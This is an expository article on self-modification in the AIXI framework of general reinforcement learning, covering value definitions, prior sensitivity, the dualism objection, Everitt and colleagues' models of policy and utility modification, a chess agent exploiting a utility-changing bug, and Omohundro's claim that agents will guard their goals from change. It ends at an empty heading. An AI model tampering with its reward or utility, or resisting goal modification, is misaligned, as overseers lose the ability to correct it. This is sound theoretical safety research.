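# Self-modifying agents in the AIXI framework of general reinforcement learning

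## Agents, environments and histories

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error how to collect a numerical reward. General reinforcement learning is its most abstract branch. Researchers in this branch assume almost nothing about the agent's environment and mostly ignore how much computation the agent needs, to find out what an ideal learner would do. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

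In the standard AIXI framework, nothing can change the agent itself. Real programs, however, may have write access to their own source code, and a robot can damage the computer that controls it. Since the late 2000s, a small literature has extended the framework to agents that can change themselves or be changed by their environment. Understanding its results requires knowing the standard definitions.

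### The loop and its parts

At each time step $t$, an agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, each from a finite set. In ordinary reinforcement learning the percept consists of an observation and a reward, $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

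The history $h = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_te_t$ is the complete record of actions and percepts so far. We write $ha$ for this history followed by one more action $a$, and $hae$ for the history followed by that action and the resulting percept $e$.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, or a distribution over actions if the agent randomises. It covers histories that never come about as well as those that do. A belief $\rho$ gives the probability $\rho(e\mid ha)$ of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. An environment is a function of the same type, so any environment can serve as a belief. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, which the agent does not know, and $\nu$ for any candidate. A policy and a belief together fix the probability of every history:

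$$\rho^{\pi}(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\rho(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k),$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$.

A utility function $u$ represents the agent's goal by giving each history a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the score is the latest reward, $u(h)=r_t$. A knowledge-seeking agent can instead use $u(h)=1-\rho(h)$, which gives higher scores to histories that were less probable under the agent's belief $\rho$. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prefer utility functions to plain rewards because a utility function can take the agent's own actions into account, which helps when the agent might tamper with the reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that an AIXI-like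 agent still has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function, roughly one on which the distant future has little influence.

The last component is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. Utility that arrives $k$ steps from now counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as utility now, which keeps the total finite over an infinite future. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. The first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight when $\gamma=0.9$, compared with the first 459 steps when $\gamma=0.99$.

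### Value

The value of a policy is the discounted utility it can expect from here on. Two functions define each other. $Q^\pi(ha)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi(h)$ is the value of following $\pi$ straight away:

$$Q^{\pi}(ha)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u(hae)+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(hae)\,\bigr],\qquad V^{\pi}(h)=Q^{\pi}(h\,\pi(h)).$$

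To evaluate an action, the agent considers each percept that might follow and adds the utility of the resulting history to the discounted value of continuing from there. It then averages these sums, weighting each by the probability it assigns to the percept. The subscript on $V$ shows which distribution is used for the average, so $V^\pi_\mu$ is the value of $\pi$ in the true environment and $V^\pi_\nu$ is its value in the candidate $\nu$.

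The optimal values $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the highest that any policy can reach, and an optimal policy reaches them after every history. An optimal policy always exists in this setting because the sets of actions and percepts are finite, utility has an upper limit, and the discount weights have a finite sum. If two actions tie for the highest value, an optimal policy can take either.

With the recursion above, values run from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Many authors, including Kim and Lee (2026) in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, multiply these values by $1-\gamma$ so that they run from 0 to 1. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes some theorems about AIXI easier to read.

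### What "general" means

Most work on reinforcement learning deals with Markov decision processes, in which what comes next depends only on the latest observation and the next action, not on the rest of the history. The general theory drops this assumption. Leike illustrates why with the example of shopping at a supermarket, where you have to remember what is missing at home because you cannot see it from there. An agent in such a world needs its whole history, so policies and beliefs take $h$ as input and not just the current percept.

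The general theory also drops ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time whatever policy it follows. If this assumption holds, the agent can recover from any mistake. An agent that loses an Atari game can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may be unable to.

No policy can do well in every environment if some environments contain traps. Suppose that in one environment, starting with action $a$ leads to reward 1 forever and starting with $b$ leads to reward 0 forever, while in a second environment the effects of the two actions are swapped. A policy that starts with $a$ gets no reward in the second environment, a policy that starts with $b$ gets none in the first, and a policy that chooses by a fair coin flip gets half the reward on average in each. Learning doesn't help, because the agent has to take the first action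 before it has learned anything and can't undo it afterward. To call one agent better than another, we therefore have to say how much each environment counts.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

Take a countable class of environments and give each member $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu>0$, with weights that sum to at most 1. The mixture is

$$\xi(h)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(h),$$

where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ returns the percepts in $h$ when the agent takes the actions in $h$. The actions enter as inputs and have no probability of their own, so what the agent does is not, by itself, evidence about which environment it is in. The percepts are evidence. After history $h$ the weight of $\nu$ becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$, which is Bayes' rule: environments that gave high probability to what happened gain weight at the expense of the others.

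Hutter's mixture is universal because its class contains every environment that a program can compute. The usual weights are $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Other weights also give a universal mixture, such as $1/(i(i+1))$ for the $i$-th environment on a list, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025) mention in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. These weights sum to exactly 1. Hutter's mixture can also be defined, up to a constant factor, using a universal Turing machine, which can run any program for any other machine if given a translator. The machine runs random bits as its program and reads the agent's actions, and the mixture is the probability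 that it prints the percepts in $h$.

The class has to be slightly wider than the computable environments, because some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can filter out all such programs, because that would require solving the halting problem. Such a program defines a semimeasure, a distribution whose probabilities may sum to less than one. If the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the probability that no percept comes. Hutter therefore uses all lower semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approximate increasingly well from below, though there may be no way to compute how close an approximation is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, regard semimeasures as primarily a technical trick, while *Death and Suicide in Universal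 Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying.

AIXI is then the agent with belief $\rho=\xi$, with the latest reward as utility, and with an optimal policy for that belief:

$$\pi^*_\xi(h)\in\arg\max_a\,Q^*_\xi(ha).$$

### A two-step example

A simple example has two steps and two environments, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, each with weight 1/2. Rewards are either 0 or 1, without discounting. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in $\nu_1$ and 0.2 in $\nu_2$. Action $b$ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in both.

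On the first step the actions look equally good. The expected reward of $a$ is $0.5\cdot0.8+0.5\cdot0.2=0.5$, the same as that of $b$. The difference lies in what the agent knows afterwards. If it has taken $a$, two things can have happened:

| Result of $a$ | Probability | New weight of $\nu_1$ | Expected reward of $a$ next | Expected reward of $b$ next | Best next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
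| pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.50 | $a$ |
| pays 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | $b$ |

Starting with $a$ is therefore worth $0.5+0.5\cdot0.68+0.5\cdot0.50=1.09$. If the agent starts with $b$, the result is equally likely in both environments, so the weights stay at 1/2 and the second step is worth 0.5 whatever the agent does, for a total of 1.00. The difference of 0.09 is the value of the information gained by starting with $a$. The agent needs no curiosity bonus to seek this information. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI explores when doing so is likely to lead to more reward later, and stops when it no longer is.

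The figure of 1.09 is an average over the two environments. The same policy earns 1.54 on average in $\nu_1$ and 0.64 in $\nu_2$. An agent that knew the environment would earn 1.6 in $\nu_1$ and, by always taking $b$, 1.0 in $\nu_2$. Its average would be 1.3, so not knowing the environment lowers the average by 0.21 here.

### What the theorems establish about AIXI

AIXI is optimal in the same averaged sense, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior (the initial weights). This follows from AIXI's definition and does not guarantee anything about its performance in any single environment.

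A stronger result about what AIXI learns is that, for any true environment $\mu$ in the class and any policy $\pi$ the agent follows, the difference $V^\pi_\xi(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)$ goes to zero with probability 1 as the history grows. The proof has three steps, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. Since $\mu$ is one of the terms in the mixture, $\xi^\pi(h)\ge w_\mu\,\mu^\pi(h)$ for every history. Whatever can really happen has positive probability under $\xi$.
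2. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, this is enough for the predictions of $\xi^\pi$ about the entire future to converge to those of $\mu^\pi$. The largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any one event shrinks to zero.
3. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two values can differ by no more than that gap.

The agent learns the value of the policy that it follows, but it need not learn the value of other policies. If the two-step example is extended to many steps, an agent that always takes $b$ will predict the rewards of $b$ perfectly but never discover whether $a$ gives a reward of 0.8.

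This is why AIXI can fail at asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's value to approach the best achievable value over time. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not have this property in all computable environments. Part of the problem affects every agent that never randomises. Kim and Lee cite an earlier result by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, no deterministic policy gets and stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in every environment. Extra exploration helps, and Leike proves a form of asymptotic optimality for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the value of its actions directly, without a model of the environment, and takes a random action at a small fixed rate.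 They prove that it comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum if the true pattern of returns is among the hypotheses it considers.

Asymptotic optimality is not obviously desirable, though. In a world with traps, an agent can achieve it by falling into one, because every policy is then about as good as the best. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp, which is weakly asymptotically optimal, must take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

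Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the criterion is too weak to single out AIXI. Any policy and a supposed rival choose different actions at some history. An environment can lead up to this history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent acts as the policy does and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse in this environment, which is computable because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

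No one can run AIXI. Leike proves that it is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that is guaranteed to settle eventually on the right one. A policy whose value is within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's can be limit computable, since it does not have to determine which of two nearly equal values is larger. Hutter's resource-limited variant, AIXI*tl*, by contrast, does not converge to AIXI. AIXI is thus harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains an AIXI.

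### How much depends on the prior

The two-step example shows that the starting weights can decide whether the agent learns at all. Let $p$ be the initial weight of $\nu_1$. For $p$ between 0.2 and 0.5, starting with $a$ is worth $0.64+0.9p$ and starting with $b$ is worth 1. Below $p=0.4$ the agent takes $b$ at both steps, because $b$ gives it no information about the environment. If the true environment is $\nu_1$, the agent misses the better action and cannot discover its mistake. A longer future makes trying $a$ more valuable, but for any fixed discount factor below 1, the agent still takes $b$ forever if $p$ is small enough.

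One might hope that the universal prior is immune to this, since it gives every environment some weight. Leike and Hutter prove that it is not, with a construction they call the dogmatic prior. Pick any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. Then form a new mixture

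$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in the class has positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make identical predictions, so percepts leave their weights unchanged at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. If the agent deviates, it earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.048 when $\varepsilon=0.05$. As long as following $\pi$ has a value above 0.05 under $\xi$, the agent's only optimal action is to keep following it.

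The resulting agent can do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with reward 1 for each correct prediction, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior copies $\pi$ and scores one third, while random guessing would score one half. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", which makes the percepts that matter independent of the actions, so every policy counts as optimal.

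Defenders of AIXI can reply that these priors come from contrived universal machines, and that the choice of machine should not matter in the long run. The second point holds for pure prediction but not for acting. In prediction, a different machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Genewein and colleagues note that people often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit for this kind of reason, but grant that it may matter in practice. The argument does not extend to acting because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit even when its prediction was wrong.

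Ruling out the contrived machines is also hard. Requiring the machine behind the prior to imitate some standard machine with only a few extra bits would not exclude the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.05$, which needs only five. The translation in the other direction is long only if $\pi$ or $\varepsilon$ is complicated, and someone still has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, with no nontrivial optimality result that is independent of the choice of machine, which seems right given the available proofs. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise reports that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and that added exploration is the remedy. Much of the work on self-modification does not depend on solving this problem because it leaves the agent's belief open, as in Everitt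 and colleagues' work, where $\rho$ can be $\xi$ or something far more modest.

### Why learning is not self-modification

In this framework, learning does not change the agent, even though the agent behaves differently at the end than at the beginning. The agent in the two-step example takes $a$ when there is no history, $a$ again after $a$ and a reward of 1, and $b$ after $a$ and a reward of 0. Its second action depends on what happened, but the rule that determines that action was complete before the first step.

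Everitt and colleagues also count the practical algorithms Q-learning and SARSA as following one fixed policy from histories to actions. These closely related algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state and adjust the estimates after every reward. The action that the agent prefers in a given state can therefore change over time. But the estimates are a function of the history, so a fresh copy given the same actions and percepts would arrive at the same numbers. If the algorithm explores at random, the policy gives a distribution over actions, which is also fixed for each history.

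AIXI's weights are functions of the history $h$, and Leike observes that reaching a history does not change what the agent had planned to do there. This depends on time-consistent discounting, which means that the agent does not change how it values one future step relative to another just because both are closer.

Self-modification changes the function itself. Suppose something overwrites one line of the table above, so that after $a$ and a reward of 1 the agent takes $b$. The percepts are the same and the evidence still favours $a$, but the agent now follows a different policy, and the expected total falls from 1.09 to 1.00.

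The distinction between learning and overwriting the policy matters because of how the agent plans. The equation $V^\pi(h)=Q^\pi(h\,\pi(h))$ applies the same $\pi$ at every later history. This is correct for a learner, however much it learns, but for an agent that can replace $\pi$, it gives the value of a future in which the replacement never takes effect. If the overwriting happens after certain histories and not others, an outside observer can still describe the agent before and after it as a single function from histories to actions.

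## How self-modification is written into the framework

AIXI's policy is fully specified before its first action, and the computation that carries it out happens outside the world, where nothing can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. Critics call this picture dualistic or Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

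*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the problems facing agents that are part of their world, uses the same comparison. Its gamer, Alexei, can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. A second character, Emmy, plays real life. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, is smaller than they are, and can alter or damage the parts she thinks with. AIXI describes an agent like Alexei. Each hypothesis in its mixture is a program that repeatedly reads an action from the agent and outputs a percept. These programs do not compute the actions themselves, although Wyeth and Hutter also study a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses do.

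### The dualism objection

Critics argue that, because of this separation, AIXI cannot represent its own death, cares only about its inputs, and cannot consider improving its own code. Rob Bensinger makes all three arguments in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender of AIXI.

The usual example for the objection about death is a robot that drops an anvil on the computer running AIXI. AIXI plans for the time steps after the impact as it does for any others, because its hypotheses still include those steps. A defender can answer that AIXI doesn't need a concept of death if it learns from experience which actions lead to bad percepts. Engineers could lower the reward whenever the robot lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. They could also deliberately interfere with the robot in small ways, such as holding a magnet to a fuse to slow an arm, until AIXI accurately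 predicts how changes to its hardware affect its percepts.

Bensinger has several answers. A robot that rescues climbers has to work close to cliffs, so a blanket punishment for approaching them won't work. The training also teaches AIXI what its engineers consider deadly, and they may be wrong. Small, temporary punishments do not teach it to expect zero reward forever, so it may still jump if it suspects a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. AIXI may also notice that it is punished only when a human hand is near the button, and test what happens once the hand is gone.

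Every learner shares part of this difficulty, because none can learn by trial and error to avoid a fatal action. People know what a falling anvil would do to them because they have seen what happens to others and assume they are similar. Bensinger's deeper claim is that AIXI cannot make this inference. It can predict in detail what an anvil does to another machine of the same make, but none of its hypotheses identifies AIXI with such a machine.

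AIXI already gives some weight to the possibility that its percepts will end, because Hutter's mixture contains programs that stop printing. Bensinger objects that a program that reproduces all past percepts and then stops will be longer than some program that reproduces them and continues, so it gets less weight. If it is 20 bits longer, AIXI puts the chance that dropping the anvil ends its percepts at about one in a million. With a reward of 0.5 per step and $\gamma=0.9$, leaving the anvil alone is worth 5. If AIXI otherwise expects no change, dropping the anvil is worth slightly less than 5, so AIXI leaves it alone. But if it expects 0.51 per step afterwards, perhaps because the camera's housing seems to block the view, dropping the anvil is worth about 5.1, so AIXI drops it. A small probability of death therefore stops AIXI from destroying itself only if it expects almost no gain from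 doing so.

The 20 bits are open to dispute, however. After enough experience, the best predictor of AIXI's percepts may be a program that simulates the physics of the whole room, including the camera and the wire that carries the reward. In that simulation, a crushed camera sends a blank signal and a cut wire carries no reward, whatever actions the program receives as input, so it needs no special rule about death. AIXI would then avoid the anvil as it avoids anything else followed by zero reward. Bensinger replies that for every such program there are simpler ones that fit the past equally well and predict something else after the impact. He gives no proof, and an exception to physics for one machine normally makes a program longer. Still, a program that takes actions as input already contains one such exception, at the point where the actions enter. Whether AIXI would drop the anvil therefore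 seems to depend on what it has had the chance to learn, which is a weaker criticism than the claim that none of its hypotheses can represent death.

AIXI's hypotheses do not include a world that contains an AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that in such a world, results that assume the true environment is in the hypothesis class do not apply. One of these is the theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy. *Embedded Agency* notes that a weaker guarantee still holds. Since $\xi(h)\ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(h)$ for every history $h$, AIXI predicts its percepts nearly as well as any computable $\nu$ does. If we measure error by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, AIXI's total error exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $K(\nu)$ bits. This bound covers only predictions along the path the agent takes, and does not show that the agent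 chooses good actions.

Damage that leaves the machine running but changes what it does is a harder case than death. Suppose a robot can push left, for a reward of 1, or right, for a reward of 0. Whenever a magnet is on its casing, in view of its camera, the robot pushes right whatever AIXI chose. The standard definition doesn't specify what AIXI does after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen, and what it learns about the magnet depends on this. In the usual extension, AIXI treats the recorded actions as the ones it chose. Every push to the left gave a reward of 1 and every push to the right gave 0, so the magnet seems to make no difference. AIXI expects to keep receiving 1 per step with the magnet permanently in place, but it would actually receive 0. Alternatively, AIXI can ignore the recorded actions and recalculate from the percepts what it would have chosen at each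 step. It then has evidence that choosing left gives a reward of 0 when the magnet is there, and so has a reason to avoid the magnet.

AIXI can cope with any computable tampering of this kind by recalculating. Let $f$ be the rule that turns chosen actions into executed ones. The environment and $f$ together form another environment, in which an action sometimes has the effect of a different one, and AIXI's mixture already contains it. An AIXI that recalculates therefore receives any sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untouched AIXI would in that other environment. This answers much of the objection, but it assumes that the machine always computes the chosen action correctly and errs only in carrying it out, whereas a blow to a real computer can change which action it chooses.

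The criticism that AIXI is concerned only with optimising its inputs is about its goal. AIXI maximises reward, which is part of the percept, so the outside world matters only for predicting percepts. A different utility function can change this even if the agent is still modelled as separate from its environment. For example, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) has the agent learn a model of its environment and computes utility from the states of that model.

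The remaining objection is that AIXI cannot improve its own code. An ideal AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it gains nothing from faster code, but critics have devised a game in which it would still have to rewrite itself. A robot with cargo worth \$1 meets a partner with cargo worth \$100. The partner will trade only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory contain a short program that is certain to hand over the \$1 cargo. AIXI runs on the robot but controls only the output register. It can hand over the cargo but cannot replace its own program with the required one, so it never gets the \$100 cargo, however long it trains.

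Defenders have proposed a workaround in which the robot treats each of AIXI's outputs as a complete program, runs it, and then restores AIXI from a backup. AIXI can now win the \$100, but only because whoever built the robot foresaw the need for a temporary program and arranged for AIXI to be restored. AIXI's own planning still doesn't allow for a different policy at the next step.

### Choosing the next policy

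Everitt and colleagues make room for one by splitting each action in two:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\;p_{t+1}).$$

Here $\check a_t$ is a world action, such as a motor command, from a finite set $\check{\mathcal A}$. The second part, $p_{t+1}$, is the name of the policy that the agent will use at the next step. It comes from a set of names $\mathcal P$, and a function $\iota$ assigns a policy to each name, so $\pi_{t+1}=\iota(p_{t+1})$. Computer programs are a natural choice of names, with $\iota$ as the interpreter that runs them. One time step then goes as follows:

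1. The current policy $\pi_t$ reads the history and outputs a world action and a name.
2. The environment returns a percept $e_t$.
3. The policy $\pi_{t+1}$ reads the history, now longer by one action and one percept, and outputs the next pair.

The agent picks its next policy before it sees $e_t$, but that policy can still respond to $e_t$ because it is a rule for all histories. The agent leaves itself unchanged by naming its current policy again, and a policy that always does this is non-modifying. If $\mathcal P$ contains only one name, the agent has no choice about its next policy and the model reduces to the standard one.

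The model represents deliberate and accidental changes in the same way. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. For the rover, the world action is "drive forward" and the policy name stands for whatever policy the damaged computer will carry out.

This is a strong idealisation. The agent can combine any world action with any named policy at any time, whereas a real rover cannot hit the rock and also choose to keep its computer intact. The agent also knows which policy each of its actions will give it. Everitt and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that an agent that refrains from harmful changes when it can make any change will also refrain when it can make only some. They leave relaxing the second to later work. The second seems more serious, since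 a rover that doesn't know what the rock will do to its computer has no reason to steer around it.

The action contains a name for the next policy instead of the policy itself because there are too many policies. Even without self-modification, an agent with two world actions and two possible percepts can face $1+4+16=21$ different histories in its first three steps, so it has $2^{21}$, or about two million, deterministic policies for those steps. Over an infinite lifetime, there are more policies than finite strings to describe them.

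Allowing every policy to be part of an action would lead to a contradiction. Each policy $\pi$ would then have a history $h_\pi$ whose only action selects $\pi$. If there are at least two actions, we could define a policy $\delta$ that, after each $h_\pi$, does something other than what $\pi$ would do there. But $\delta$ is itself a policy, so it would have to differ from itself at $h_\delta$. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he used to prove that a set always has more subsets than elements. Everitt and colleagues state the contradiction in terms of size, with the set of all policies having to be larger than itself.

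Using names avoids the contradiction but leaves some policies unnamed. If the names are ordinary programs, for instance, only computable policies have names, and AIXI's policy is not computable. But $\iota$ can be any assignment of policies to names, so the modeller can reserve a name for a particular policy, and Everitt and colleagues prove that we can assume an optimal policy has a name. They also have to prove again that an optimal policy exists, because the usual guarantee relies on a finite set of actions, and infinitely many names create infinitely many actions.

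### Choosing the next utility function

In the second model, the action selects the agent's next goal instead of its next policy:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\;u_{t+1}),\qquad \pi_t(h)\in\arg\max_a Q^*_{u_t}(ha).$$

The agent follows a policy that is optimal for its current utility function $u_t$, so a new utility function changes its behaviour indirectly. This looks more restrictive than choosing a policy outright, because the agent can only end up with policies that are optimal for something. In fact every policy is. For a deterministic policy $\pi$ over world actions, define

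$$u^\pi(hae)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a=\pi(h),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any utility function allows. Every deviation earns 0 at that step, which lowers the total. An agent with this utility function therefore does exactly what $\pi$ would do, whatever it believes about the environment. For example, giving the learner in the earlier two-step example a utility of 1 for taking $b$ and 0 for taking $a$ makes it always take $b$. The constant function $u=1$ also makes $\pi$ optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too, so it does not determine which one the agent follows.

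Conversely, a utility function can serve as the name of a policy. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of utility functions and $\iota(u)$ is an optimal policy for $u$, choosing a utility function amounts to choosing a policy. The two models differ only for an agent that evaluates its future with the utility function it will have then, because changing the function also changes the evaluation.

Neither model lets the agent edit its belief $\rho$ directly. Any change in behaviour that a new belief would cause can already be made by changing the policy. Hibbard adds that an agent has to recognise a better predictor by checking predictions against its history, because it cannot do so by looking ahead with its current predictor. The standard framework already includes this kind of learning.

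### Realistic and ignorant measures

In the standard framework, a policy and a belief fix the probability of every history. Once the policy can change, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of calculating these probabilities from an initial policy $\pi_1$:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{re}}^{\pi_1}(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\pi_t(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad \rho_{\mathrm{ig}}^{\pi_1}(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\pi_1(a_t\mid h_{<t}).$$

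The realistic measure $\rho_{\mathrm{re}}$ takes each action from the policy that the previous action named. The ignorant measure $\rho_{\mathrm{ig}}$ takes every action from the initial policy, as though naming another policy had no effect. Both use $\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ for the percepts, and they agree if the initial policy is non-modifying.

In the two-step example, let $\pi_1$ be the optimal learner, and suppose that when it first takes $a$, it also names the policy that always takes $b$.

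| | Ignorant measure | Realistic measure |
|---|---|---|
| Second action after a reward of 1 | $a$ | $b$ |
| Second action after a reward of 0 | $b$ | $b$ |
| Probability of earning 1 twice | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Expected total reward | 1.09 | 1.00 |

The standard value function gives the ignorant figure, which is too high even by the agent's own belief about the environment.

### Modification-independence

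For a history $h$, let $\check h$ be $h$ with the names or utility functions deleted. For example, $(\check a_1,p_2)\,e_1\,(\check a_2,p_3)\,e_2$ becomes $\check a_1e_1\check a_2e_2$. A function is modification-independent if it gives the same result for any two histories with the same $\check h$. Everitt and colleagues assume that the belief $\rho$ and every utility function are modification-independent.

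Under the assumption, designers cannot simply write a utility function that penalises self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider doing without such penalties an advantage. Some changes are useful, such as switching to faster code that makes essentially the same decisions, and it may be hard to write a penalty that spares only those.

Under this assumption, the agent's belief lets the next percept depend on its code only through the world actions that the code produces. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it excludes the game with the \$100 cargo, where the partner inspects the robot's memory, so what the robot sees next depends on which program is there, even if its movements are the same. It also excludes another game that critics have posed for AIXI, in which the partner cooperates only if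 the robot stays cool, so a robot that cannot stop computing heavily gets 1 point instead of a possible 2. Other excluded cases are a screen that displays the agent's source code and an engineer who notices a change and reverses it.

The model also does not penalize computation, so two programs that always choose the same actions have equal value, even if one runs faster. Unlike AIXI, an agent in this model can represent a change to its own code, but the model leaves out many of the reasons a real program might benefit from one.

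### Policy functions and codes

Everitt and colleagues' model resembles two earlier ones. Hibbard defines self-modifying policy functions, which return a world action together with the next policy function, $\pi(h)=(a,\pi')$. His histories record actions and observations but not policies, so beliefs and utilities are modification-independent without a separate assumption. The diagonal argument does not apply either, since it requires histories that mention policies. However, a non-modifying policy function has itself as part of its own output, which standard set theory does not allow. Hibbard therefore allows policy functions to be programs, since a program can print its own source code. He proves that a suitably defined agent in this model keeps its policy function if, among other conditions, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.

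*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) makes the agent's code part of the environment, which may read it and write to it. Everitt and colleagues equate these codes with the policy names in their own framework. In Ring and Orseau's model, however, the program the agent selects may not be the one that runs at the next step, because the environment can overwrite it.

Even an agent that can rewrite its whole program depends on something it cannot rewrite. Hibbard notes that in Orseau and Ring's earlier work, the programs run on unalterable hardware. The function $\iota$ has the same role in Everitt and colleagues' framework. The agent can choose any named program, but it cannot change how $\iota$ interprets it.

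### The chess agent

To illustrate utility modification, Everitt and colleagues describe a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves as strings, such as "Knight F3". Each percept contains the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The initial utility function is the latest reward, $u_1(h)=r_t$, and the designer expects the agent to look for good moves. But because of a bug in the interface, the agent's utility function becomes the constant 1 if it submits a certain command instead of a move.

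In the notation above, the command is an action whose second part is the function $u_{t+1}=1$. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from wireheading, in which an agent subverts its evidence or reward. If the agent hacked the chess program to report wins that never happened, its percepts would be false but its utility function would be unchanged. The command leaves the percepts accurate, but the agent's utility no longer depends on them.

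Once the utility function is constant, every move is optimal, so the agent has no reason to play well. Its future is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ under the new function, the highest value possible, but only what arbitrary moves earn under $u_1$. Whether the agent submits the command depends on which function it uses to score the future and whether it foresees that a different policy will choose its later moves.

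## Three ways to value a future in which the agent may change

An agent that changes its goal stops working towards the old one, so the change usually looks like a mistake by the old goal's standard. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) used this observation to argue that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Everitt and colleagues later set out to formalise this argument.

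*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, explains why self-modification calls for special care. The benefit of more efficient algorithms lasts for the rest of an agent's existence, and so does the damage from accidentally altered goals. Omohundro therefore expects self-modifying agents to study themselves closely and spell out their goals before they change anything. In his example, a mutation or a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, and the agent starts to act against everything it wanted before.

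Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored somewhere. First, a utility function could refer to its own stored copy, for instance by measuring how long that copy has the value zero, and the agent would then do best to overwrite it. Second, an agent short of memory could delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Third, an agent in a conflict could give itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm it, and show this desire to its opponent as a deterrent. He credits the last case to Carl Shulman.

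### Hibbard's proposition

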